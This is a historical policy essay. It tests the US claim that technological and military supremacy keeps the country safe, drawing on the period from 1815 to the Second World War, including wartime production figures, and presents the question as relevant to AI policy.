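# Whether American Security Has Depended on Technological and Military Supremacy, and What That Implies for AI Policy

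## The claim that supremacy kept the United States safe, and how history can test it

The United States government holds that the country is safe because it is ahead of every other country in wealth, technology and arms. In the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the Trump administration wrote that keeping the country's economic and technological preeminence is in the long term "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". No later strategy has replaced it. The German Marshall Fund's *The US National Security Strategy Turns One*, a December 2026 review of the strategy's first year, looked ahead to two more years of it.

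Officials now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Whether it is sound depends partly on whether supremacy was what made Americans safe in the periods when they were safe.

### Three claims inside one

The administration wrote that because strength deters, the country must have the strongest economy, the most advanced technologies and the most capable military. It called the economy "the necessary foundation of our military" and said the technology sector gives the armed forces a "qualitative edge".

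Productive capacity, a technological lead and military dominance are separate things, and a country can have one without the others. Productive capacity is how much a country can make and how quickly it can convert its factories to war production. A technological lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Military dominance is superiority in forces that already exist. In 1939 the United States had enormous industry and barely 300,000 people in uniform; by 1945 it had 12 million. Today it clearly has the forces, or at least the budget for them. According to the political scientist David Welch, it accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending in 2020, though that share doesn't measure how quickly a rival could copy an American weapon.

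A second mistake is to treat being ahead as supremacy. Supremacy is an advantage so large that no rival can contest it. Evidence that being ahead helped the United States therefore does not show that the country needed supremacy. Officials move between the two. The 2025 strategy calls for "military overmatch" around Taiwan but rejects global domination as a goal. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 calls for a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific and disclaims any wish to dominate China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026).

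### What counts as security

Researchers have to define security before they can find out what produces it. The political scientist David Baldwin (1997) made this point about his whole field in *The concept of security*. He also borrowed a rule from earlier work on concepts, that a definition should not make a claim true by wording alone when researchers ought to investigate it.

The government's usage breaks that rule. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes leadership in science and technology as "itself a national security objective". If leadership is part of what security means, a country that loses its lead becomes less secure by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise.

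A definition that leaves the question open has to be narrower, with security meaning freedom from conquest, large-scale attack, and coercion over vital interests. Coercion here means a threat that forces a government to give up something it cannot do without, such as territory or access to the sea. The journalist Walter Lippmann held in 1943 that a nation is secure if it need not sacrifice its core values to avoid war and can keep them, if challenged, by winning one. The second condition ties safety to victory, so his definition leans towards the answer that strength provides safety. Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, quoted Lippmann but described security, in its objective sense, as the absence of threats to values a nation already has. He also pointed out that some weak and exposed countries of his day felt safer than the United States did.

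The phrase "national security" has a broader meaning now than it once did. In *Total Defense* (2025), the historian Andrew Preston traces the broad meaning to the 1930s. Before then, Americans rarely used the phrase, and often applied it to other matters, such as financial stability or unity among the country's quarrelling sections. A review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books mentions a National Security Bank and a National Security Life and Accident Company. When Americans discussed foreign dangers, they spoke of self-defence. Reason's *How 'National Security' Came Unmoored From Americans' Actual Security* (2025) summarises Preston as saying that they meant fending off attacks on the country itself.

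Franklin Roosevelt broadened the idea of national security because he was losing the argument over whether Germany and Japan threatened the United States. In the late 1930s, former president Herbert Hoover maintained that the two countries were odious but posed no threat, and polls showed strong opposition to entanglement in their wars. In an earlier article, excerpted by Bunk as *Trump's National Security Justification for Tariffs*, Preston wrote that Hoover was indisputably right on the main point, that neither country could feasibly attack the continental United States, let alone occupy it. Roosevelt responded in a 1937 speech in Chicago by calling for a quarantine of an "epidemic of world lawlessness." Over the next four years, he used the phrase "national security" nearly as often as all earlier presidents combined, according to the book, or more often, according to the earlier article.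 Under his standard, dangers to the nation included those that were far away or far in the future, as well as threats to its beliefs.

Preston's reviewers accept his date more readily than his explanation. Julius Krein, writing in the Claremont Review, objects that industrialisation had really changed the dangers. He argues that faster ships and better weapons had made the oceans less of a barrier, and that keeping up with military technology had begun to require a permanent establishment. Samuel Moyn argues in The New Republic's *Why America Got a Warfare State, Not a Welfare State* that the attack on Pearl Harbor, not the new vocabulary, settled the debate over intervention. Sean Case's *How to Tell a National Security Story* (2025) discusses Preston alongside a rival history by Peter Roady. In Roady's account, Roosevelt had included economic security in the meaning of "national security",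 and conservative business campaigns narrowed it to military affairs.

*Historians and the Isolationists*, by the historian Eric Rauchway (2025), raises the objection most relevant to the definition, which is that Hoover's United States left out the territories. The people of Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico were citizens by law, and the Axis attacked all three places. Even a narrow definition of security has to count them, so Hoover's confidence looks less well founded than Preston allows.

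How broadly a country defines security largely determines how much strength it seems to need. Wolfers explained that a state acquires a base to protect something it already has, then has to protect the base too, and that this process, pushed to its logical conclusion, "does not stop short of world domination". American usage after 1945 moved some way toward that conclusion. A journalist wrote in 1946 that there was no security except total security, and the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 concluded that the American homeland is the planet. The 2025 strategy promises a tighter definition of the national interest, but it lists propaganda and predatory trade practices among the things to protect the country from, and it says that "No adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk." Two oceans and a modest navy might keep out an invader, but only supremacy could meet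 that last standard, and perhaps not even supremacy, since Russian missiles can destroy American cities today.

### Deterrence and the security dilemma

The administration's claim depends on what "deter" means. To deter an attack is to prevent it by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose country A could gain something it values as much as one of its own cities by attacking country B. B has 100 nuclear missiles, each able to destroy a city. Ninety are in silos, where A can destroy them in a surprise attack, and ten are on submarines that A cannot find. Even if A destroys all ninety, B can still destroy ten cities. If A's leaders think there is only a one-in-five chance that B would fire back, they must still expect to lose an average of two cities for a gain worth one.

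The ten missiles at sea give B a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. If A has such submarines too, each country can destroy the other whoever strikes first, which strategists call mutual vulnerability. B does not need to be stronger than A for this, or to have any silos. The United States relies on the same logic. The White House describes the country's nuclear forces as submarines hidden across the oceans, land-based missiles dispersed over vast territory, and bombers with flexible alert, so that "no single breakthrough defeats all three."

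Suppose A, wanting only to protect its people, builds a shield that can stop ten missiles. B then loses its second strike. Because B cannot be sure what A intends, it orders ten more missiles for its submarines. Until these are at sea, B has a reason in any crisis to fire the missiles in its silos before A can destroy them. Once they are at sea, twenty missiles would survive a surprise attack and ten would get through the shield. A is then as vulnerable as it was before, but it has paid for the shield and gone through a dangerous period.

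In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and their response can leave the first state no better off. Wolfers observed in 1952 that a nation seeking a very high level of security also comes under suspicion of hiding aggressive aims. When the dilemma is strong, pursuing supremacy can create some of the danger it is meant to remove. The official claim that supremacy kept the United States safe is more plausible if rivals lack the means to respond or do not feel threatened, which makes the dilemma weak.

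### Four explanations of the same safety

Since 1815 no foreign state has conquered any part of the American mainland or mounted a large-scale attack on it. At least four explanations fit that fact.

The official explanation for American security is that rivals hold back because US supremacy leaves them no hope of winning. Presidents of both parties have held this view. The scholar William Wohlforth has argued a version of it for the years after the Cold War, as part of a long dispute between advocates of primacy and advocates of restraint. If the explanation is right, the country should be safest when its lead is largest and less safe as rivals catch up.

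C. Vann Woodward, a historian of the American South, attributed the country's safety to geography. He called it "free security" because wide oceans gave the United States protection that European states needed large armies to get, and no strong neighbour threatened its land borders. If he was right, the country should have been safe well before it was powerful, and should have become less safe once bombers and missiles could cross the oceans.

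A third explanation applies only to the nuclear age. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first, having more weapons added very little to its security. If he is right, a country should remain safe after losing superiority, so long as both sides keep that ability.

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school in international relations, tied American security to the balance among the other powers. As Wolfers summarises him, he wanted the United States to have no rival in the Western Hemisphere and wanted a balance of power in Europe and in Asia. On this view, America's safety depends heavily on allies who resist a would-be conqueror on their own continent, and the danger rises when one hostile state comes close to dominating Europe or Asia, however far ahead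 the United States is.

The White House's 2025 strategy lists a broad network of alliances, vast oceans and "borders at no risk of military invasion" among the country's assets. It also calls for a robust nuclear deterrent and commits to maintaining balances of power. But it ranks preeminence above all of these as the surest protection, and that ranking is the part of the claim that history can test.

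### The test

Four questions do most of the work in any given period.

1. How large was the lead? The answer has to specify a lead in what: factories, technology or forces in the field. It also has to say whether the United States was merely ahead or beyond challenge.
2. How long did it last? If rivals catch up before the leader can turn an invention into weapons, or weapons into a settlement, the lead may buy nothing.
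3. What harm did it prevent? This is the hardest to answer, because successful deterrence leaves no event to observe. Wolfers thought that the chance of a future attack could never be measured objectively, though hindsight sometimes shows how far a country's fears departed from the real danger. The best evidence is a rival that wanted to attack or coerce, considered it, and held back because of American strength. A change in a rival's conduct when the lead appears or vanishes is weaker evidence but still useful. Mere survival is worth little, since on Wolfers's reading of history the survival of major powers has only exceptionally been at stake.
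4. Does a rival explanation account for the result equally well? If it does, the period gives supremacy no special support, though it does not count against it either.

The history of one country can more easily refute the claim that its security depended on supremacy than prove it. The claim means that supremacy was necessary, so one long period of American safety without supremacy would refute it in that form. One period in which the country had supremacy and still suffered a large attack or gave way to a threat would show that supremacy was not sufficient. Historians cannot measure how much supremacy contributed in the decades when the United States also had oceans, allies and nuclear weapons, because they cannot rerun the twentieth century with a weaker United States, or with Germany as its neighbour instead of Canada. The causes also reinforced one another, since the oceans let the country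 industrialise undisturbed, industry paid for its weapons, and its strength attracted allies.

Comparison with other countries helps a little. Wolfers remarked that nobody could reasonably think Canada was as threatened in 1952 as Iran or Yugoslavia. Canada borders the same oceans as the United States and has never come close to supremacy, which favours Woodward's explanation. But Canada also has a strong and friendly neighbour in the United States, which would have good reason to defend it against an invader, so people who credit supremacy can also cite Canada's safety as evidence.

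## Safety without a large military, 1815 to 1940

Between the end of the War of 1812, in early 1815, and the Japanese attack on Hawaii in December 1941, no foreign power launched a large-scale attack on the United States. For most of that time the country had a tiny army and a second-rate navy, and for roughly the first seventy years it did not lead the world in industry either. This period is the closest there is to a direct test of the claim that American safety depends on supremacy.

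### How far behind the country was

In the early 1890s the American army had 27,000 men, including officers, according to *Forces of the Nations of the World and their Cost*, a pamphlet of the time that listed 150,000 for Persia. Russia then kept about 977,000 men under arms in peacetime, Germany 593,000, France 524,000 and Italy 247,000. The gap was still wide in 1914. *Strength of the German Army 1890 1914*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the peacetime German army of that year at about 801,000. Schools History's *Military Statistics* lists 200,000 for the United States, the same as for Serbia. The American figure probably includes the part-time National Guard, because the regular army had only about 98,000 men.

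The navy ranked higher, at least by tonnage. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives the United States 169,000 tons of warships in 1880, fourth in the world, against 650,000 for Britain. By 1914 it had 985,000 tons and ranked third, behind Britain and Germany. Tonnage overstates the earlier fleet's strength. In 1874 an American officer, Foxhall Parker, complained that the navy could not manoeuvre as a fleet. Its only armoured ships held the whole formation to 4.5 knots, and its wooden steamers carried old smoothbore guns that British ships outranged. The United States became joint first at sea only in 1922, when the Washington naval treaty gave it parity with Britain in battleships.

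The United States spent little on arms even when it could easily have spent more. Before 1914 it spent less than 1 per cent of national income on defence. Kennedy puts the share at 1.5 per cent in 1937, compared with 5.7 per cent for the British Empire, 9.1 per cent for France and 23.5 per cent for Germany. This restraint may not have led other countries to arm less. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) studied military spending in sixteen countries between 1870 and 1913 and found that low spending by Britain and the United States encouraged other states to spend more.

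The United States probably overtook Britain in manufacturing in the late 1880s or the 1890s. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that Britain produced 22.9 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1880 and the United States 14.7 per cent; by 1900 Britain's share was 18.5 per cent and the United States' was 23.6. After overtaking Britain, the country led in productive capacity but not in military forces. If industrial capacity deters rivals as much as a fleet does, that lead could explain the country's safety from then on, but not in the decades before 1880, when Britain still manufactured more.

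### Woodward and Bemis on free security

In "The Age of Reinterpretation" (1960), Woodward argued that the United States had enjoyed free security, protected by the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic oceans and by the British navy, which policed the Atlantic at British taxpayers' expense. He thought this security had shaped the country much as free frontier land had, and that modern weapons had abruptly ended that protection.

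*American Foreign Policy and the Blessings of Liberty*, by the diplomatic historian Samuel Flagg Bemis (1962), describes a century of American "isolation and security". It notes that the United States doubled its territory within about fifty years of 1815 with armed forces smaller than those of even the smallest European powers. By 1914 this was no longer true, since Belgium's army was smaller than the American one. Bemis left out the large forces raised for the wars with Mexico and the Confederacy because the country disbanded them promptly. He attributed its easy success to distance, the quarrels of European states, and the position of Canada, which the United States could attack if Britain went to war with it. He thought the country was so secure that it could fight a civil war without lasting harm to its foreign relations.

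### Distance, Europe's quarrels and the British navy

The Atlantic made attacking the United States slow and expensive, and made holding territory there a much larger undertaking than reaching it, but it did not prevent a humiliating British raid in August 1814. *Strategic Surprise* (Weber, 2014) describes how some 4,500 British troops landed in Maryland, beat a larger American force in little more than three hours, and burned the Capitol and the president's house. They left Washington the following evening. The core of the British force had boarded ship in France on 2 June and did not enter Chesapeake Bay until 15 August. Its commander had orders to create a diversion to help the army defending Canada and to avoid any extended operation far from the fleet. Four months after the raid, the two governments signed a peace that restored the prewar situation.

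The timing of the raid also supports what Bemis wrote about European quarrels. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War's Pervasive Naval Dimensions*, the American war was a sideshow for Britain, which could spare few troops or ships until Napoleon fell. In mid-June 1814, soon after news arrived that the allies had taken Paris, President James Madison warned the governor of Virginia that Britain could now send a much greater force across the Atlantic.

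Americans stayed safe during the long peace after 1815, so European wars that kept Britain busy cannot fully explain their security. Some histories credit the peace itself, and the stable balance of power behind it, with keeping Europeans out of the Americas. The most likely explanation that covers both war and peace is that no single state controlled Europe. Each power had strong neighbours and could not safely send its main army overseas, even in peacetime. Morgenthau's account of American security also depends on this condition.

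The British navy is the most disputed cause of American safety in this period. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1948 that British naval power had backed the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 against new European colonies in the hemisphere. Britain had its own reasons to keep France and Spain out of Latin America, but it was also the power most able to hurt the United States. *Pax Britannica* (McGrath, 2014) reviews the historian Rebecca Berens Matzke's study of the disputes over the borders of Maine and Oregon between 1838 and 1846. Officials in Washington knew that Britain could blockade or attack the main American ports with impunity. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, sent more ships to the Great Lakes and the Pacific coast to reinforce this threat, and both disputes ended in compromise.

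Matzke concludes that British naval strength deterred the Americans. Critics object that eight years are too few to support general conclusions about the century, but the evidence from those years is enough to undermine the simple account in which the Royal Navy protected the United States. The United States accepted less land than it had claimed but lost nothing essential.

Matzke's own account suggests that Britain, despite its naval power, did not take more partly because war would have interrupted profitable trade and investment, and partly because it had already secured the territory it considered vital. Canada's vulnerability explains much of the rest. The Americans could not defeat the Royal Navy, but they could invade Canada, and Britain would have had to fight a land war thousands of miles from home to keep it. The United States could deter Britain, though weaker, because it could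 do serious damage in one place. That deterrence would have worked without any American lead in ships, factories or technology.

### The Civil War and the ironclads

The Civil War of 1861 to 1865 gave European governments their best chance to weaken the United States permanently, by helping the Confederacy win independence. In *The Littoral World*, Howard Fuller (2015) argues that American coastal power stopped them, and he calls British protection of the United States a myth. During the war the Union navy grew to more than 600 warships, including 82 ironclads built or under construction. Many of the ironclads were monitors, low armoured ships whose designers sacrificed ocean range for thicker iron and heavier guns. The Royal Navy remained stronger on the high seas, but Fuller argues that near the American coast it would have faced a force built for those waters.

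His best source is William Gladstone, then Britain's finance minister. In a confidential paper of July 1864 on the defence of Canada, Gladstone wrote that the Americans could now send ironclads along the coast into the St Lawrence River, where they might be "too numerous for us to deal with" using ships sent across the Atlantic. Private testimony from inside a rival government is strong evidence of deterrence, though Gladstone had a motive to rate the danger highly because he wanted Canada to take over its own defence.

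The ironclads came too late to fully explain British restraint. In November 1861 a Union warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain threatened war, and Abraham Lincoln, who wanted to fight "one war at a time", let the envoys go. Gladstone acknowledged in his paper that Britain had held the military advantage at that moment. The first monitor did not fight until March 1862, and the Union had few others that autumn, when the British cabinet debated joining France in an offer to mediate and decided against it. American coastal power may well have discouraged intervention in 1864, but it cannot explain British restraint in 1861 and 1862, when intervention was most likely. The Union also had an enormous army by then, so the war is a poor example of safety without arms.

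Other countries in the hemisphere were less secure. Spain took back the Dominican Republic in 1861, and French troops occupied Mexico City in 1863 and put an Austrian archduke on a Mexican throne. The Royal Navy did not stop either intervention. Both powers withdrew after the Union won the Civil War, Spain in 1865 and France by 1867, though they also faced stubborn local resistance. These interventions count against Churchill's version and somewhat in favour of Fuller's.

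Later events count against the view that either navy was indispensable. The United States let its fleet decay into the one that Parker described, and nobody attacked. In 1872 Britain even paid the United States $15.5 million in gold for damage done by Confederate raiders built in British yards. Fuller quotes another naval historian, Craig Symonds, who thought it was reasonable to largely ignore the coasts for two decades after the Civil War.

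### Whether this was supremacy on a regional scale

People who credit supremacy for American security have a serious reply, which is that the United States had it where it mattered. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *Surprise, Security, and the American Experience*, argues that the burning of Washington led to a strategy of "strength beyond challenge" across North America that lasted more than a century. John Quincy Adams, secretary of state and later president, devised the strategy. According to a review of the book in the Washington Times (2004), Adams saw weak neighbours as a danger and used that reasoning to take Florida from Spain. Later leaders used it to justify seizing Texas and California.

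John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so the safest position is to be the only great power in one's own region. He adds that large bodies of water make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world. He considers the United States the only modern country to have achieved regional dominance, and he treats its conquests and its pressure on European powers to leave the Americas as steps towards that goal.

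The United States did conquer territory in this period. The war of 1846 to 1848 and the earlier loss of Texas together reduced Mexico's territory by about half, and the small standing army that Bemis described existed largely to subdue Native nations. In the same address, Bemis called the continent "empty". Alexis de Tocqueville had written in 1835 that Americans had no neighbours and so no conquests to fear. "Free security" meant security for the United States, and much of the burden of providing it fell on the peoples whose land it took.

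Regional dominance, though, does not explain American safety well for most of the nineteenth century, because Mearsheimer places its completion near the century's end. In the 1840s Britain could still threaten American ports at will, and it governed Canada until 1867. Preston reverses cause and effect. In his account, as The New Republic summarises it, Americans could be "unusually aggressive and acquisitive" because no great power endangered them at home. Mexico's weakness also had little bearing on whether Britain or France would send an army across the Atlantic.

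Dominance in North America did prevent a different danger. An independent Confederacy, or a Mexico strong enough to hold California, might have offered a European enemy ports, food and an army already on the continent. Mearsheimer is probably right that Americans would then have needed much larger forces. This supports a modest version of the supremacy claim, that a country is safer without a strong rival on its land border. But worldwide preeminence cannot have been necessary, because for some seventy years the United States was safe from conquest while it trailed at least one European power in industry and several in arms.

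### What ships and aircraft had changed by 1940

Bemis dates the end of the easy years to the 1890s, when Germany and Japan began building first-class navies. Britain had risked losing Canada in a war with the United States, but neither Germany nor Japan had a comparable possession at risk. Meanwhile, the United States had acquired territory that Japan could threaten, first Alaska and then, in 1898, the Philippines. It had one modern fleet for two oceans, so strategists wanted a canal through Central America. Steam-powered steel ships had also shortened the ocean crossing, and the Claremont Review of Books describes a succession of popular books, which its reviewer considers overwrought, in which foreign armies overran the feeble American defences.

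After Japan bombed Chongqing and Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, many people concluded that distance no longer protected anyone, although no bomber in service in 1940 could cross the Atlantic with a load of bombs and return. The practical worry was that an enemy might acquire airfields in Brazil or the Caribbean, or bring its aircraft by ship, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor. Naval officers were by then arguing against waiting for an enemy at the shoreline. *American Sea Power 1941 and Beyond* (1941), in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, quoted a German general who had cited the American Civil War as proof that passive coastal defence could never be relied on for lasting success.

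Bemis believed that the fortunate age "cannot recur", because submarines could now bombard cities on both coasts with nuclear weapons. *Defending the Homeland Requires a Global Presence*, from the pro-military advocacy group JINSA, also starts from Woodward's point about the protection the oceans once gave, and concludes that the country must now defend itself from positions abroad. That conclusion does not follow from the loss of the oceans' protection alone. A missile launched from Russia can fly over overseas bases as easily as over the sea, so neither distance nor military dominance can now protect American cities as distance once did.

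An invading army still has to cross the water with its food and fuel, and a state that sends one still has to worry about its own neighbours. Those parts of the nineteenth-century case remain useful for judging how large a military the United States needs to prevent conquest. They are of little help against computer attacks, because an intruder can damage a power grid from another continent and the victim may not know whom to punish.

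## Industrial output in the Second World War

In 1939 the United States spent about 1 per cent of its national income on the military. By 1943 it was spending 42 per cent and making more combat aircraft than Germany and Japan combined. The Second World War is the strongest historical evidence that productive capacity protects a country. It is much weaker evidence that such capacity deters attack, because Japan and Germany both went to war with the United States when the American economy was larger than theirs put together.

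### What each side produced

The table gives the output of the great powers in billions of dollars at 1990 prices, from Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998). The totals group countries by the coalitions of 1942, so the Allied side includes the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, and the Axis side includes France once Germany had occupied it.

| GDP | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
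|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 869 | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 | 1,474 |
| Britain | 284 | 287 | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | 331 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 366 | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | 343 |
| Germany | 351 | 384 | 387 | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | 310 |
| Japan | 169 | 184 | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | 144 |
| All Allies | 1,629 | 1,721 | 1,757 | 1,798 | 1,862 | 2,064 | 2,325 | 2,342 |
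| All Axis | 686 | 747 | 835 | 911 | 903 | 895 | 748 | 466 |

The Allies produced 2.4 times as much as the Axis in 1938. Their advantage fell to two to one in 1941, then grew to about three to one in 1944 and five to one in 1945. Most of the growth came from the United States, which added more to its annual output between 1938 and 1944 than the whole Axis had produced in 1938. Estimates of American growth between 1940 and 1945 differ. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* puts it at 72 per cent, while Harrison's series implies 56 per cent.

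The gap in weapons production was wider than the gap in GDP. Harrison counts each country's weapons only from the time it entered the war. The next table therefore leaves out American output before 1942, and its Soviet figures for 1941 cover six months.

| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combat aircraft (thousands)** | | | | | |
| United States | – | – | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
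| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Soviet Union | – | 8.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| **Tanks and self-propelled guns (thousands)** | | | | | |
| United States | – | – | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Soviet Union | – | 4.8 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 29.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
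| Japan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Major naval vessels (Germany: submarines only)** | | | | | |
| United States | – | – | 1,854 | 2,654 | 2,247 |
| Britain | 148 | 236 | 239 | 224 | 188 |
| Soviet Union | 33 | 62 | 19 | 13 | 23 |
| Germany | 40 | 196 | 244 | 270 | 189 |
| Japan | 30 | 49 | 68 | 122 | 248 |

From 1942 to 1944, the Allies made 2.6 combat aircraft, 4.7 tanks and 5.5 major warships for each one the Axis made. The United States outbuilt Japan at sea by about fifteen to one.

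### Converting the factories

American industry took three to four years to reach peak wartime output. In May 1940, as German armies overran France, Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Aircraft plants had already begun expanding to fill British and French orders. The government paid for most of the new factories and hired manufacturers to run them. Chrysler began building a tank plant outside Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first tank the following April. Ford broke ground for a bomber factory at Willow Run in the spring of 1941, struggled with it through 1942, and was completing roughly one bomber an hour by 1944. Carmakers kept building civilian cars until the government stopped them in February 1942.

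Preparing to mass-produce weapons was the slow part. Engineers had to redesign weapons that skilled fitters had built by hand, so that workers with a few weeks' training could assemble them from identical parts. Toolmakers then had to make the presses, dies and fixtures. Once the line was running, any improvement to the weapon meant stopping production to change the tools, so managers resisted improvements. German firms preferred small workshops and constant refinement, which kept their output low until they began to adopt mass production in 1942 and 1943. German aircraft output then nearly tripled in two years.

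The United States also had two advantages that a country cannot count on having again. The Depression had left it with far more idle capacity in 1938 than any other great power, so it could expand war production without giving up much else. Its factories were also safe from bombing. Harrison observes that poor economies tended to collapse under massive attack, as China's did after 1937. Britain and the Soviet Union did the fighting while American industry prepared.

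### Kennedy's thesis and the failure of deterrence

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Kennedy argues that military power follows relative economic strength over the long run. States that grow faster than their rivals can eventually afford larger forces, and the side with more productive resources has usually won long wars between coalitions. He allows for geography, morale and generalship, and he doesn't expect military and economic rankings to match in any given year. He also warns of overstretch, in which a state takes on more commitments than its economy can support and spends on arms what it should have invested. He gives an estimate that the United States had 41.7 per cent of the world's "war potential" in 1937, against 14.4 per cent for Germany and 3.5 per cent for Japan.

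Harrison's account fits the thesis only from 1942 onwards. Before that, he argues, military skill counted for more than economics, and Germany and Japan inflicted huge defeats on a richer coalition. They failed to complete their victory mainly for military reasons too. Economic strength decided the war because some of their enemies survived long enough for it to matter.

Industrial superiority did not prevent the war from reaching the United States. Within about six months of Pearl Harbor, Japan had taken the Philippines, Guam and two of the Aleutian Islands from the United States, whose economy was more than five times as large. Harrison explains that Axis leaders saw the quality of their forces as a substitute for industry, and did not expect their enemies to mobilise very vigorously. Nicholas Spykman, a Yale political scientist writing during the war, thought that Germany and Japan had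 decided to strike before American war industries reached full production. If so, the prospect of American supremacy helped to provoke a preventive attack.

### Beckley on wealth and fighting power

Total output can be a misleading measure of power, because a large poor country consumes most of what it produces. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley proposes measuring net resources, which are a country's assets minus its liabilities. The liabilities include feeding, policing and protecting its people. Full accounts do not exist for past centuries, so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough substitute. He compares this index with the course of several long great-power rivalries and the results of wars and disputes since 1816, and finds that it is a better predictor of the winner than GDP or the standard composite index of power.

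In Harrison's figures for 1938, China's GDP was nearly twice Japan's, but income per head was three times higher in Japan, so the index rates Japan about 1.6 times stronger, which fits what happened after 1937. The index does badly on the eastern front. Germany and the Soviet Union had almost equal GDPs, and the index rates Germany more than twice as strong, yet the Soviet Union won.

Beckley (2010) had earlier argued, in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, that development also makes for better soldiers. He used records of 381 battles fought since 1900, divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's in each, and tested whether the side with the higher income per head did better. The richer side did do better, even after he allowed for numbers of troops, tanks, aircraft and guns. If he used natural logarithms, an attacker with twice the defender's income per head suffered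 about a quarter fewer casualties per enemy casualty than an attacker with the same income per head as the defender, other things being equal. Once he included income and the other factors, military spending per soldier and schooling made no difference, and most of the apparent effects of culture disappeared. Democracies fought somewhat worse than their wealth predicted, and so did countries with recent coups.

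His two reasons are that rich countries make better equipment and can keep it running, and that they can afford to wear it out in training. The Soviet Union kept many weapons in storage because the engines in its T-62 tanks reportedly lasted 500 hours or less.

The finding on culture is less secure than the finding on wealth. When Beckley controlled for religion and measured development by energy use or steel production instead of income, development no longer had a significant effect and two of the cultural differences reappeared. The Second World War is a further difficulty. Americans were richer per head than Germans, but Harrison writes that the Allies knew they could not make better soldiers than the Germans or the Japanese and planned instead to have more of everything.

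### Ordinary weapons and a few important inventions

Much American equipment was no better than the enemy's. Harrison judges that Germany made better weapons of most kinds than the United States did, and that neither the Americans nor the British built a good tank. The Sherman's main gun fired its shell at 620 metres a second, and the German Panther's at 925. The P-40 fighter could reach 550 kilometres an hour, and the Messerschmitt 109G could reach 630. American submarines began the war with a torpedo that often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix it until late 1943. One exception was the P-51 Mustang, which was faster than the German fighters and had more than four times the range of the 109G, so it could escort bombers deep into Germany.

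A technological lead mattered most when it helped one side find the other. In 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft and precise enough to detect a submarine on the surface. American laboratories and factories developed radar sets around it and made them in large numbers, and by 1943 Allied aircraft were using them to hunt German submarines in the Atlantic. The proximity fuze, also a British idea that Americans put into mass production, used a tiny radio set to explode a shell as it passed near its target, so gunners no longer had to hit an aircraft directly or guess when the shell would reach it.

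Codebreaking may be the best example of a technical lead making up for a shortage of ships. By June 1942, before most of the new American warships had been built, US Navy cryptanalysts had read enough Japanese messages to learn that the next attack would be on Midway. The navy was waiting there with three aircraft carriers. It sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of its own.

These advantages came partly from allies, and the United States still needed factories to exploit the first two. Germany led in jet fighters and ballistic missiles but deployed them too late and in numbers too small to change the result. In *No Clear and Present Danger* (1972), the political scientist Bruce Russett generalizes from such cases that modern industrial states share much the same science, and that the leader takes so long to build a new weapon in quantity that a rival has time to catch up. He argues that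 the atomic bomb fitted this rule because the United States had only two in August 1945 and used them on an enemy it had already beaten.

### The Soviet share of the fighting

Soviet forces did most of the fighting on land against Germany. In his calculations, Harrison assigns 90 per cent of the German armed forces to the eastern front from 1941 to 1943, and two-thirds after that. This complicates the claim that American industry won the war. The Soviet role also complicates Kennedy's thesis, because the Soviet economy was smaller than the German one from 1941 to 1944, and at its lowest point was about two-thirds the size.

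The Soviet Union nevertheless built four times as many tanks as Germany in 1942 and almost twice as many aircraft. It did this by spending 61 per cent of its national income on the war and by concentrating on a few simple designs. So the eastern front is evidence that weapons output matters, but not that the larger economy wins. A smaller economy can produce more weapons than a larger one if its government is willing to impose enough hardship. By Harrison's estimate, the war killed 18 to 19 per cent of the Soviet population he counts, compared with 1 per cent or less in the United States.

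American supplies helped the Soviet Union, but mostly after the German army had failed to take Moscow. Russett notes that little reached Russia from the Western Hemisphere in the early years, and that about half of all deliveries up to the middle of 1942 came from Britain. The trucks, food, aluminium and radios that arrived from 1943 did a great deal to keep the Soviet army moving west. The historian Phillips O'Brien adds that Germany put more of its war production into aircraft, submarines and anti-aircraft guns than into equipment for its army, so a count of divisions understates what the British and Americans destroyed.

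American industry mainly enabled the United States to keep other countries fighting and to choose when to join them. The war was much less dangerous for the United States than for any of those countries.

### Whether the United States would have been unsafe had it stayed out

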